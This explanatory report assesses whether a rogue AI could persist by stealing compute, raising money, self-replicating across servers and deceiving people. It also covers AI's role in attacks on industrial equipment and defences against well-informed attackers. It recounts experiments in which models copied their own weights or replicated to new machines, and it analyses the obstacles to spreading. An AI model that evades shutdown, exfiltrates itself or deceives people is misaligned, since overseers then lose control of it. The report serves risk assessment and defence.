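Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six abilities that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, according to the online reading guide *Superintelligence 8*. They include hacking, which the AI could use to steal hardware and money, and social manipulation, which it could use to win people's support. Either could help it escape human control. A comment in the guide suggests that one ability can make up for another. An AI with ordinary social skills might still get people to help it if it had enough money, which it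 could get by hacking. In the warehouse case, an AI that could not deceive the manager might have gone back to looking for a software flaw.

Bostrom had in mind an AI far better at these things than anyone around it, but later versions of the argument assume less. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, credit METR with introducing the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. This model treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat.

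The argument needs five premises: the AI has a motive to persist, it can get computing power, it can get money, it can keep running when someone shuts down the machine it is using, and it can deceive or pay people to do what it cannot do itself.

### A motive to persist

Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives a system reason to avoid being shut down. This applies especially to long tasks, because an agent does better at them the longer it runs and the more computing power it controls. Training may strengthen this tendency. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that models rewarded for solving problems aggressively might take extra computing power simply because it helps.

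Models have tried to copy themselves in some tests, but mostly in situations that testers designed to provoke it. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, was trained on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its own weights out in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

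The AISI test of July 2026 gives some evidence that agents protected resources they needed for a task. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that several agents shared one GitHub account, which could make only 5,000 requests an hour. One agent posted instructions telling the others to use the allowance sparingly and to add to shared files without overwriting them. The agent that appealed against a suspended account was also trying to keep a resource. But according to the published accounts, no agent tried to move its model to another machine to outlast the test.

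A person can also supply the motive by telling an agent to continue indefinitely. That person is the agent's sponsor for as long as it does what they want. If they lose control of the agent, it may still have the instruction.

### Running on other people's models

Running a model costs money, so criminals steal access to models that someone else pays for. Security companies call this LLMjacking, where LLM stands for "large language model".

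Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an agent, captured by Symantec in the summer of 2026, that criminals designed to run on exposed AI models. Their software searches the internet for models that anyone can reach and sends each one a goal and a list of about 74 tools. The model plans the attack and chooses the tools, and the software runs them against other victims. The criminals instructed the model to look for targets, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that use the victim's processor to mine cryptocurrency. According to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026), the agent was also meant to keep reinfecting the same machines.

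Some of the tools searched for more leaked keys and open models. Symantec took this as a sign of a design "meant to sustain itself, with each compromise capable of funding the next", as quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode'*. That is close to what a rogue AI would need to sustain its own campaign. But Symantec's decoy never ran the tools, and the company did not say how many victims the agent had, if any. The agent is also not rogue, despite the headline, because people built it to attack.

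If each action took ten seconds, the agent would reach the limit of 100,000 actions in about twelve days, far less than the two to four months the Carbanak thieves spent inside a bank.

Other attackers have used the same source of computing power. Between March and May, sensors run by the security firm Zenity Labs recorded three operators taking over exposed model servers, according to Infobae. One directed an automated attack at a working French auction site. Early in the year, two other companies counted 175,000 publicly reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries. Ollama is a program for hosting models on one's own machine, and about half of the servers were set up to let the model take actions as well as write text. Many of them probably run small models, which would be bad at hacking.

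### How much access thieves can steal

Stolen passwords and keys for commercial AI services give access to better models. In September 2024 the security company Sysdig estimated in *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* that such theft could cost a victim over $100,000 a day. Help Net Security reports that by 2026 Google's security firm Mandiant had responded to cases in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and that in the worst case they reached $1 million before anyone stopped them.

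$100,000 would pay for 20 campaigns like the Cairn hacker's, at about $5,000 each, or attacks on some 24,000 websites. At AISI's prices, it would buy nearly 1,200 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 at a cyber range. These figures are for a bad day rather than a typical one, and much of the stolen access goes to other customers through underground shops, which resell it for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. According to TechRadar, one shop charged five times as much once a prompt passed 100,000 tokens, which would be expensive for an agent that has to reread long notes.

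A company can lose money this way without using AI. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services, and then asked for a higher limit on the graphics processors that run most AI models.

One objection is that stolen access does not last. In one case Google describes, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before the credentials were revoked. Providers also close accounts. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or more than two a day. An AI that depends on a single provider's model can lose its ability to plan at any moment, and a worse model may not be able to do the task.

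An attacker with many stolen keys can replace each one as it fails. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a server on which attackers managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. If one in 65 were a working AI key that lasted a day, those keys, used one after another, would keep an agent running for a year. But keys stolen together tend to stop working at the same time, because the owner replaces them all when the theft is discovered, and a provider that recognises the agent's behaviour can look for it under other keys. Stolen access is therefore a well-documented way to run a short campaign, but there is much weaker evidence that it could sustain one for months.

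### Money

Google has called the cost of good models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers. A rogue AI that steals computing power needs less money, though it may still have to rent servers or pay people.

A rogue AI would not need much hardware or money to sustain its own campaign. The smallest model that Air and colleagues got to copy itself runs on one graphics processor, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, so running a copy for 30 days would cost $720 to $1,440.

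A rogue AI could fund itself through crime. A day after Symantec's decoy received the agent's instructions, it received a program for mining the cryptocurrency Monero, apparently intended for machines that manage security cameras. Extortion can bring in much more. Biometric Update's *Agentic ransomware attacks show LLM ‘narrating its own intent the entire way’* describes JADEPUFFER, an operation that the security company Sysdig considers the first extortion attack run from start to finish by a language model. The model stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed a database. When one login failed, it fixed the problem in 31 seconds. Sysdig points out that running an agent on stolen AI access costs almost nothing.

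The attack still had a human operator who could receive and spend a ransom. An AI can hold cryptocurrency without a bank account, but many things it might buy require a name, an address or an identity check. The North Korean operatives who use AI to keep engineering jobs show one way around this, in which a person supplies the identity and collects the wages. An AI without a sponsor would have to find such a person or invent a false identity.

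### Copying itself to new machines

An AI that runs its own model does not depend on a provider. To move to a new machine, it has to copy its weights, its instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools, then get the copy working. If the copy can do the same, shutting down one machine does not end the campaign.

AISI has tested the skills an AI would need to sustain its own campaign. AI models' success rate in these tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although AISI still considered success in the real world unlikely. One set of tests, RepliBench, covers four areas: getting resources, copying out a model's weights, installing the model on new machines, and remaining there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries. RepliBench scores each skill separately, and an AI with a 60%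 chance in each of the four areas would get through all four about 13% of the time if the chances were independent.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published an experiment that combined the steps. They told an agent to break into a server running a deliberately flawed website, find the machine's password, and install a working copy of a model on it. Open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B.

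| Model | Attempts, leaving out refusals | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 33% |

Breaking in was easier for the Claude models than installing a working copy of the model. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 attempts but got a copy working only twice. Nearly all of the improvement over nine months was in moving and installing the model. Some models often refused the task, including Qwen3.5-122B, which refused in 77 of 124 attempts, but the refusals were inconsistent and changed with the wording of the request.

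In another demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single instruction. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland then reached a machine in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

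This is the best evidence that an AI could remain active by spreading, but the conditions favoured the agents. They knew the address of each target, and there were no defences. Each website had one fairly simple flaw and stored the password for the machine, which real websites rarely do. The agents were also following orders, so the experiment did not test whether they would copy themselves unprompted.

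### Finding enough suitable machines

Hardware may be the most serious obstacle to spreading. Most servers on the internet have no suitable graphics processor. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two expensive processors. The strongest closed models may need far more, and an AI would first have to steal their weights from the developer.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. To keep spreading, each copy must on average produce at least one more before someone removes it. If *n* is the number of machines a copy can try in that time, *s* is the share that are suitable, and *p* is its chance of success on a suitable machine, the average number of new copies is

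*R* = *n* × *s* × *p*.

Suppose a copy tries one machine an hour and lasts ten days, which Air and colleagues cite as the median time a company takes to detect an intrusion. It can then try 240 machines. If one in a hundred is suitable, and the copy succeeds on a third of those, *R* is 0.8 and the copies gradually die out. If two in a hundred are suitable, *R* is 1.6 and they multiply. Nobody has measured the share of suitable machines for a real agent. Air and colleagues did not test whether their agents could find such machines, and they think finding them is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

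Smaller models could ease the problem. Qwen3.6-27B did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B on a single processor, and Air and colleagues expect models like it to run on consumer hardware. But a small model that can break into an easy target may fail against a harder one. For now, an AI has to give up some skill to run on stolen machines. If it uses the best models instead, it depends on companies that can cut off its access.

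Developers have meanwhile reduced the role of self-replication in their safety rules. Anthropic's original policy listed it as a reason for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer includes it among the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

### People who can be deceived or paid

An AI may need people to pass identity checks, open accounts or reconnect equipment for it. However, the agents in AISI's July test passed several CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. Herald Business reports that Mythos 5 at first thought the internet might be simulated, but later concluded that GitHub was probably real and continued.

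The attempt to deceive the GitHub maintainer failed within days. To keep a paid helper for months, an AI would have to remain consistent, send money reliably and have an answer when the helper asked to meet. Experiments on persuasion last minutes, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI could keep up a deception that long.

Some campaigns, however, may not need people. The copies that spread from Canada to India did so without deceiving anyone. Here one ability can make up for another, as in Bostrom's argument, so the lack of evidence on paid helpers matters less to the overall argument.

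### Traces and automated defenders

The longer an AI runs, the more evidence it leaves. An agent that has to resume work after a shutdown must store its notes, tools and stolen passwords somewhere, and investigators can find them. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a security company, describes two public storage areas that agents used during the Hugging Face intrusion, which lasted about 108 hours. The company recovered 510 of the 544 files and other items stored there, and could use them to reconstruct part of the attack command by command. JADEPUFFER's programs contained comments explaining why it had chosen its targets.

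An AI that copies itself is also hard to hide. It sends very large files and keeps an expensive processor busy, so the processor's owner may notice a higher bill or slower work. AI can help with the search, as when Hugging Face used a language model to sort its alerts. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Hindustan Times that defenders "will have to embrace agentic defence" or risk falling behind.

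However, much of the Hugging Face evidence became useful only after the intrusion, and a copy that takes 30 to 60 minutes to make another can spread before anyone reads the first alert. Large file transfers are also normal at companies that work with AI, which are the most likely to own the right processors. A rogue AI can also avoid the best defenders by looking for owners who do not use AI to watch their machines, or who have not set a password. A provider or a police force might find most of the copies but miss one on a neglected server.

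### The weakest premise

A rogue AI would need computing power, money and a way to remain active. The evidence that it could get these is strongest for computing power, at least for a few days at a time, because criminals already steal large amounts of it. Criminals also use AI to make money, but people collect the proceeds. AI systems have managed to remain active in a laboratory, against easy targets.

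The premise with the weakest evidence so far is that an AI would be motivated to persist without being told to. Agents have broken rules to finish a task, but most attempts to escape or replicate have occurred in tests designed to provoke them. This could change as developers train models on longer tasks, and short tests may not reveal the change.

An agent whose makers told it to keep going and then lost control of it already has a motive to continue. In that scenario, the weakest premise is that it could stay active, because no published case shows an AI finding suitable machines on the open internet, breaking into them and replacing its copies faster than people remove them.

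## Can these attacks reach physical equipment?

The warehouse case ends with spoiled food, while most of the real attacks described so far ended with stolen money or data. But on one night in October 2026, hackers spoiled food at hundreds of French shops by changing the settings of their refrigeration equipment. Nobody has shown that AI was involved. The best-documented attempt that did involve AI targeted a Mexican water utility, and the attacker apparently never reached the machinery.

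### How operational technology differs from office computing

Most operational technology depends on controllers, small computers that read sensors and switch a pump, a breaker or a compressor in response. An office computer lasts a few years and gets updates every few weeks, whereas *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a controller that has run a packaging line for fifteen years and restarts once a year, during a planned stop. Installing an update may mean stopping the line, so owners put it off, and known flaws can go unfixed for years. Many of these devices also carry out any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it.

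Old controllers can also be fragile. Ghanem points out that aggressive scanning, which an office network would tolerate, can make them unstable. This is a particular worry with AI agents because the ones researchers have examined tend to probe everything they find, so an agent that was only exploring could stop a machine by accident.

Breaking a machine on purpose takes specialist knowledge. Anyone with access to a controller can send it a command, but an attacker who wants to wreck a refrigeration system has to know which settings would destroy its compressor. Many plants also have safety systems, separate from the normal controls, that shut machinery down at a dangerous pressure or temperature.

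Attackers usually get in through the office network, where engineers read their email and may keep passwords for the plant. Some equipment is connected directly to the internet, often because a supplier's contract requires remote maintenance access, according to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). The security company Forescout found nearly 13,000 exposed refrigeration services in 99 countries, as reported in Global Security Mag's *Nearly 13,000 exposed refrigeration services raise cybersecurity concerns for hospitals*.

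### Routers, cameras and other common devices

Homes and offices also contain networked hardware that controls no machinery, such as routers, cameras and printers. These devices are easier to seize than hardware that does control machinery, because manufacturers sell large numbers of identical units, often with the same default password, and few owners update them. One method may work on thousands of devices, and the attacker needs no engineering knowledge. Losing one usually does little harm, since the owner can reset or replace it. The exceptions are mostly devices that can help with a further attack, such as a router that gives access to an office network or a camera that shows when the staff go home.

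An attacker can also use an industrial controller to send or relay internet traffic. Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026) describes supermarket controllers that hackers had apparently used to send spam. Another controller connected to 10,643 machines in 17 hours, which suggests that it was relaying other people's traffic. SecurityScorecard, which found the controllers, has only low to medium confidence in its overall findings and has not linked them to the attacks on food. A refrigeration controller is useful for hiding traffic because it is a small computer that no security team watches. It could not run a large language model, but a rogue AI could use it to disguise where its commands came from.

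### The attack on Ukraine's electricity distributors

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. ICS-CERT, then the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, gave this figure in an alert two months later.

The attackers were people, and they had entered the networks more than six months before the attack, according to a technical analysis by the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, and E-ISAC, an information-sharing centre for the American electricity industry. They got into the office networks with spear phishing, then stole employees' credentials and used them to reach the control systems. Each company ran its electricity network with different software, so the attackers had to learn three sets of controls.

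The attackers struck all three companies within about 30 minutes, opening the breakers through the operators' own controls. They also erased computers and disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers again from their desks. A flood of telephone calls kept customers from reporting the power cuts.

One distributor said its substations were disconnected for three hours. The companies restored power within several hours by sending staff to work the breakers by hand. Their control systems took much longer to recover, and ICS-CERT reported in its alert that the companies were still operating under constraints.

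### The attacks of 2026 and the evidence of AI

Several attacks in 2026 were aimed at water, energy or refrigeration systems.

| Attack | Physical effect | Evidence that AI took part |
|---|---|---|
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, winter 2025–26 | None | Strong, though the AI failed to reach the controls |
| Israeli food plant, May | Compressors destroyed and food spoiled | The opinion of an investigator |
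| Water utilities in at least seven American states | Loss of pressure, and flooding | None public |
| British gas-turbine plant | Offline for four days | None public |
| French refrigeration, October | Food spoiled, and at least 15 fires | Not established |
| European refrigeration, November | Food spoiled, and cold rooms at blood banks warmed | Not established |

In Monterrey, an unidentified attacker had already broken into the utility's office network and was looking for data to steal. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes how Claude, working through the network for the attacker, identified one system as a gateway to industrial equipment and a valuable target. The attacker then told Claude to attack it. Claude tried likely passwords, which failed because the utility had chosen reasonably good ones. The security firm Dragos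 found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the models produced no new way of attacking industrial controls but greatly sped up the use of published methods.

The Israeli attackers got much further. They locked the plant's operators out of the refrigeration controls and changed the valves so that liquid coolant flooded the compressors. Omri Segev Moyal, whose firm Profero handled the response, thinks AI helped. In KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026), he says the attackers very quickly went from playing with the system to understanding its configuration, then tried so many settings in a short time that "it wasn't human".

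Moyal saw the forensic evidence, so his opinion carries some weight. But an ordinary program can also try settings faster than a person, and the attackers may have understood the system because they had practised. Hackers appear to have spoiled food at a small chain of Israeli grocery stores two months earlier. Globes' *מתקפת הסייבר על סופרים באירופה החלה בכלל בישראל* also reports that the attackers used AI tools, but it relies on Moyal too, so it is not independent confirmation.

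Help Net Security treats the choice of valve settings as proof that the attackers understood refrigeration. If they instead tried settings in quick succession until something broke, as Moyal describes, they needed less of that knowledge.

The French attack hit about 700 sites on the night of 11 October, including supermarkets, butchers and an abattoir. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques* reports that the attackers changed the defrosting settings, causing food losses of tens of millions of euros. On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe's freezer hacks* (2026) reports that Iran denies this and that a former FBI official suggested another state may have hired the unit. A second wave, which the French report does not cover, hit about a dozen European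 countries at the start of November.

It is not known whether an AI model carried out any part of either wave of attacks on refrigeration. Ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* describes evidence that the group behind the October attack, also known as CyberAv3ngers, has been adding AI models to its attack infrastructure. The security company Recorded Future found signs that the group uses LiteLLM, the package for connecting programs to several models. This shows that the group was preparing to use AI.

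It is not clear that the attackers needed AI. They found their targets with a search tool that lists equipment exposed to the internet, and many controllers were old or lacked updates. Gil Messing of the security firm Check Point called it "not a very sophisticated attack". The two waves are therefore good evidence that refrigeration equipment is easy to reach and that the harm can be serious, but not evidence about AI.

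As far as published accounts show, the attackers also did not need to deceive the shops' staff. The route into the French blood service in November was closer to the warehouse case. Temperatures rose in cold rooms at three of the service's blood banks after someone broke into one of its refrigeration suppliers. Nothing published so far suggests that the intruder studied the supplier's job tickets or asked anyone at the blood banks for approval.

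### What AI could add to an industrial attack

Ghanem argues that AI strengthens familiar methods rather than creating new kinds of attack. One is reconnaissance. Equipment manuals, job advertisements, procurement notices and forum posts each reveal a little about a plant, and a language model can combine them into a profile of its software, layout and working routines. An attacker could build this profile before touching the plant's network.

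The other relevant method is social engineering, in which a model can imitate the plant's routine messages, such as support tickets, software update notices and the notes engineers leave for the next shift. In Ghanem's example, an engineer receives a message about a plausible update, formatted like a real ticket, and enters his password on a fake website in the middle of a shift. Ghanem expects such messages to work far more reliably than generic phishing.

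A few cases support the first claim. In October 2024 OpenAI blocked accounts linked to Iranian hackers who had used ChatGPT to learn about industrial equipment, and in Monterrey a model worked out which system mattered. But no published case shows an attacker assembling a full profile of a plant from public documents. Ghanem supports the claim about imitation notices and handovers with reasoning but gives no measured success rate. He writes that attackers already use language models in these ways, but he cites a 2018 forecast by Brundage and colleagues, which predates the models.

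He also simulated 1,000 attacks on an imaginary factory with 120 employees. With ordinary fixed defences, 24.7% of the attacks reached the physical process. That percentage depends on the probability of success he assigned to each step, so it doesn't measure how often a real engineer would believe the message.

Ghanem's most useful point for the warehouse case is that, once the engineer has been deceived, an intruder may sabotage a controller with the same commands an engineer uses to load a new program in normal work. The sabotage differs from that work in its timing, its authorisation and the order of the steps. An intruder who knows the staff process can therefore use it both to get in and to make the attack look like maintenance.

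It is less clear whom AI helps most. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an earlier report from a Georgetown University research centre, predicted that using machine learning to model an industrial process would make good attackers better without helping less skilled ones. That argument is weaker now that language models can explain equipment in ordinary words. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, shows what unskilled attackers lack. A coding error made it delete itself, and its developers had not written the part that would open a valve. A model could plausibly have helped with both problems, but the Monterrey attacker had a model and still could not get past a password.

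### Tests on simulated industrial systems

In AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, an agent has to get through ordinary computer systems before it can attack the operational technology. DIGIT reported that when AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model got stuck in the ordinary systems. The test therefore did not measure its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, a newer version became the first model to finish the range. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* gives its success rate as about 3 in 10 attempts and marks the figure as unconfirmed. The successful attempts show that the model could complete both parts of a simulation that had no active defenders.

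Newer models are better at the office part of an attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes results that AISI published on 1 December from Zero Energy, a simulated office and research network with much stronger protection. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research section in every run they completed. The successor typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. The network contained no industrial equipment, nobody responded to alarms, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. Still, a model with this skill would be less likely to get stuck where Mythos Preview did in April.

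The American consultancy Booz Allen tested frontier AI models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory that imitated a factory. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models met all eight objectives, including moving a robotic arm. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the outer defences to operating within the industrial control systems. Another model edited the wrong version of an operator's display, detected that nothing had changed, and found the right one. The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's normal commands.

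Booz Allen had given the two models little more than the boundaries of the network. But the models had to stop for human approval before exploiting a flaw or causing any physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The test shows that the models could find and prepare the dangerous steps, but people decided whether to take them. Booz Allen sells security services and did not name the models.

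AI needed more help in two tests on single controllers. After the October attack in France, the security company Claroty had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduce known flaws in a type of refrigeration controller that the attackers had targeted. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *28 minutes et 6 dollars* reports that this took 28 minutes and cost about $6, but that researchers had to redirect Claude when it followed a false lead. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that Forescout's researchers used AI to adapt an attack from one model of controller to another, which took more than eight hours and a good deal of expert guidance.

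It is easier to test whether AI models can plan attacks than whether they can carry them out, and the results depend heavily on how the plans are scored. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. The best three produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But models sometimes left out important steps or assumed access they did not have. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* reports a full success rate of only 18 to 32% for the same three models, which is probably a better guide to what would happen if someone followed the plans.

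### Access without control

An intruder who reaches a controller can often read its data and send it commands, but whether anything breaks depends on what else limits the equipment. Most of those who read data from controllers do not try to change anything. Between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices, while all the attempts to change a value came from a single machine.

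One limit on these attacks is the time they take to cause damage. Suppose a cold room at −20°C warms by 2°C an hour when its cooling stops, and the stock spoils at −12°C. The staff have four hours to act, or three if they first learn of the problem from an alarm at −18°C. An attacker who turns on the defrosting heaters might warm the room by 8°C an hour, which leaves 45 minutes after the alarm. If the controller also runs the alarm, the attacker can switch it off, and nobody will know until morning. Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* reports that the French attackers did disable automated alerts.

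Safe limits set in software have the same weakness. At the Israeli plant, the attackers changed them before the compressors failed. A physical interlock, such as a valve that opens at a fixed pressure or a switch that cuts off a heater at a fixed temperature, is harder to defeat remotely because it is not controlled over the network. The fires in France suggest that heaters at some sites had no such cut-off, or had one that failed.

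Manual operation also limits the damage, as it did in Ukraine, and some equipment can keep running when its remote controls fail. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) compares the attacks to arson. The attackers disabled communications and remote control at many sites, but electricity and heat production continued, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland's energy infrastructure*.

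People can operate equipment safely by hand only if they know what it is doing. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model found one system that had open connections to 14 industrial devices and supplied the data for the operators' displays. Anyone who controlled that system could have changed the process while the displays showed normal readings. Staff could detect the difference by checking a separate gauge on the machine.

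In the same tests, one motor would not start remotely because a setting on the equipment reserved control for someone standing beside it. An AI would need a person on site to change that setting, which technicians may do routinely for maintenance. An attacker who knew when technicians expected such a request, and from whom, might persuade one to make the change. None of the industrial tests included a technician whom the AI could try to persuade.

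## Which defences work against an attacker who knows the staff?

Any control that depends on a request looking normal will fail against an attacker who knows what normal requests look like. The warehouse manager approved the false maintenance visit because it came with the job number and technician's name she expected, and both were right. She was not careless, but in effect she was comparing the request with the ones she usually got, and the AI had spent three weeks learning what those looked like.

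Better controls depend on something an intruder cannot get by reading, such as a device an employee carries or a colleague's answer when asked whether he made the request. Other controls limit what the intruder can do once somebody has been deceived.

### Sign-in that an imitation page cannot capture

Many companies ask for a six-digit code as well as a password. An employee fooled by a fake sign-in page will type both into it, and the attacker can use them on the real site within seconds.

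Phishing-resistant sign-in replaces the code with a security key, which may be a small separate device or a protected part of a phone. When an employee registers the key with a website, the key creates a secret for that site and never reveals it. At each sign-in, the site sends a random number, and the browser passes it to the key with the site's address. The key signs the number with the secret for that address, and the site checks the signature. An imitation page has a different address, so the key has no secret for it and cannot sign. The employee does not need to notice the imitation, and has no code to read out over the phone.

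A security key protects signing in but not the session that follows. Malware on a computer where the employee is already signed in can use the open session or copy its cookie. The programming exercise in the Binance theft put malware on an engineer's work computer, and a security key would not have stopped it.

Attackers can also ask the company to replace the key. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. Email phishing began only 6% of them, which Kutscher attributes partly to better automated controls. Phishing by telephone began 11% and was the second most common way in. Some groups called the IT help desk to get past the second login check, and others stole session cookies and long-lived access tokens. Mandiant was called in by the victims in these cases, so the percentages may not hold for all intrusions, but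 they suggest that attackers bypass a strong sign-in.

An attacker who has read the staff's emails would pass a help desk check that relies on what the caller knows, such as an employee number and a manager's name. A request to reset an account needs to be as hard to fake as a sign-in. For example, the help desk could require the employee's manager to confirm the request in person.

### Confirmation through a separate channel

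An employee can check a request by calling the supposed sender on a number from the company directory, not one from the message. A cloned voice is then much less useful to the attacker, because the call goes to the real person.

The employee in the Arup fraud looked for confirmation but accepted a video call that the fraudsters had arranged. The person who answers also has to know whether the request is real. If the warehouse manager had called the service company's desk, someone there might have found the job number in the system and told her everything was in order. But the technician named in the request could have told her he had not asked for a connection.

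The rule that staff must confirm payments by phone also has to hold when nobody answers. The Bangladesh Bank thieves sent their orders when the staff in Dhaka had gone home for the weekend. If an employee may go ahead after two unanswered calls, an attacker who knows when staff are away will choose a time when nobody picks up. The company therefore has to accept that some genuine payments will be late, even at busy times such as the end of a quarter, when delays are hardest to accept and staff are most tempted to make an exception.

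### Approval by two people

When two people must approve a payment or a remote connection, deceiving one of them is not enough. This works best if each approver uses a separate device that displays the recipient and the amount, so that malware on one machine cannot show both of them false details.

Two approvers' devices should have as little in common as possible, because an intruder who controls both can approve a request twice. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over any one approver's device. If the two takeovers are independent, the chance of getting both devices is 0.25%. But if control of one device gives the attacker a 50% chance of reaching the other, because both are on the same network, the chance is 2.5%, ten times as high. The Binance thieves used an internal AI tool to help them reach the machines of two engineers who worked on the wallets.

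The approvers can also fail together without any malware. A second approver who sees the first approval may assume the first person checked. The AI agent that tried to get malware into a GitHub project in July 2026 exploited this habit by inventing a second engineer to vouch for its code. An invented colleague would not work if the company recognised only named approvers with registered devices.

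The system that sends the money must check the approvals itself just before it sends a payment. The Carbanak thieves added payments to bank databases after the staff's check, so a second person checking at the same point would not have seen them. If each approver's device signs the recipient and the amount, the system will reject any payment without two valid signatures, wherever in the process a thief inserted it.

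Cancelling a transfer or a permission should be easier than approving one. Binance's split control of its keys slowed its response to the theft because no one person could withdraw the permission the thieves had created. A company might require two people to approve a transfer but let either of them stop it.

No published trial seems to have measured how often callbacks or second approvals stop a well-informed attacker. The case for them rests on their design and on incidents where they were missing or the attacker bypassed them.

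### Narrow permissions for AI tools

An internal AI assistant should be able to open only what the employee using it can open, and should need a person's approval before it sends messages, changes records or runs programs. That approval should happen outside the assistant, since an intruder who controls the assistant could otherwise approve these actions too.

Restricting each account to the records its owner is entitled to see would limit what an intruder could learn from a stolen account. The intruder could still ask who approves maintenance visits if the account's owner is entitled to know. Removing access that employees no longer use limits the intruder further. Kutscher also recommends regularly checking which outside services have permission to read a company's data.

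Attackers have begun to look for these tools. Kutscher describes malware called QUIETVAULT that checked infected computers for AI programs and used ready-made prompts to have them search for configuration files, which often contain passwords. The software around the models can also be vulnerable. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google's researchers counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software between January and August 2026, half of them in programs that coordinate agents. Attackers are known to have exploited only a handful, but narrow permissions limit the harm if they exploit others.

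### The evidence on staff training

Companies often respond to phishing by training their employees. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful test of such training, conducted at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system.

Over eight months in 2023, the hospital's security team sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, whom the researchers had randomly divided into five groups of about 3,950. Employees who clicked on a link saw an error page if they were in the control group and a training page if they were in one of the other four groups. The training was either a fixed text or an interactive exercise, and it gave either general advice or advice about the email the employee had just fallen for.

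UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that trained employees clicked on phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Averaged over ten emails, the rates were about 12.0% and 13.8%. In a company of 200, that would be 24 clicks on each email instead of 28, and an attacker may need only one. The headline is a little too strong if it means that training had no effect, but the effect was very small.

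The choice of email mattered far more than training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. This shows how little training can do against a well-chosen email. It doesn't measure how much knowing the staff helps an attacker, because Ho and colleagues did not design the emails to test that. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, many of them after passing several tests.

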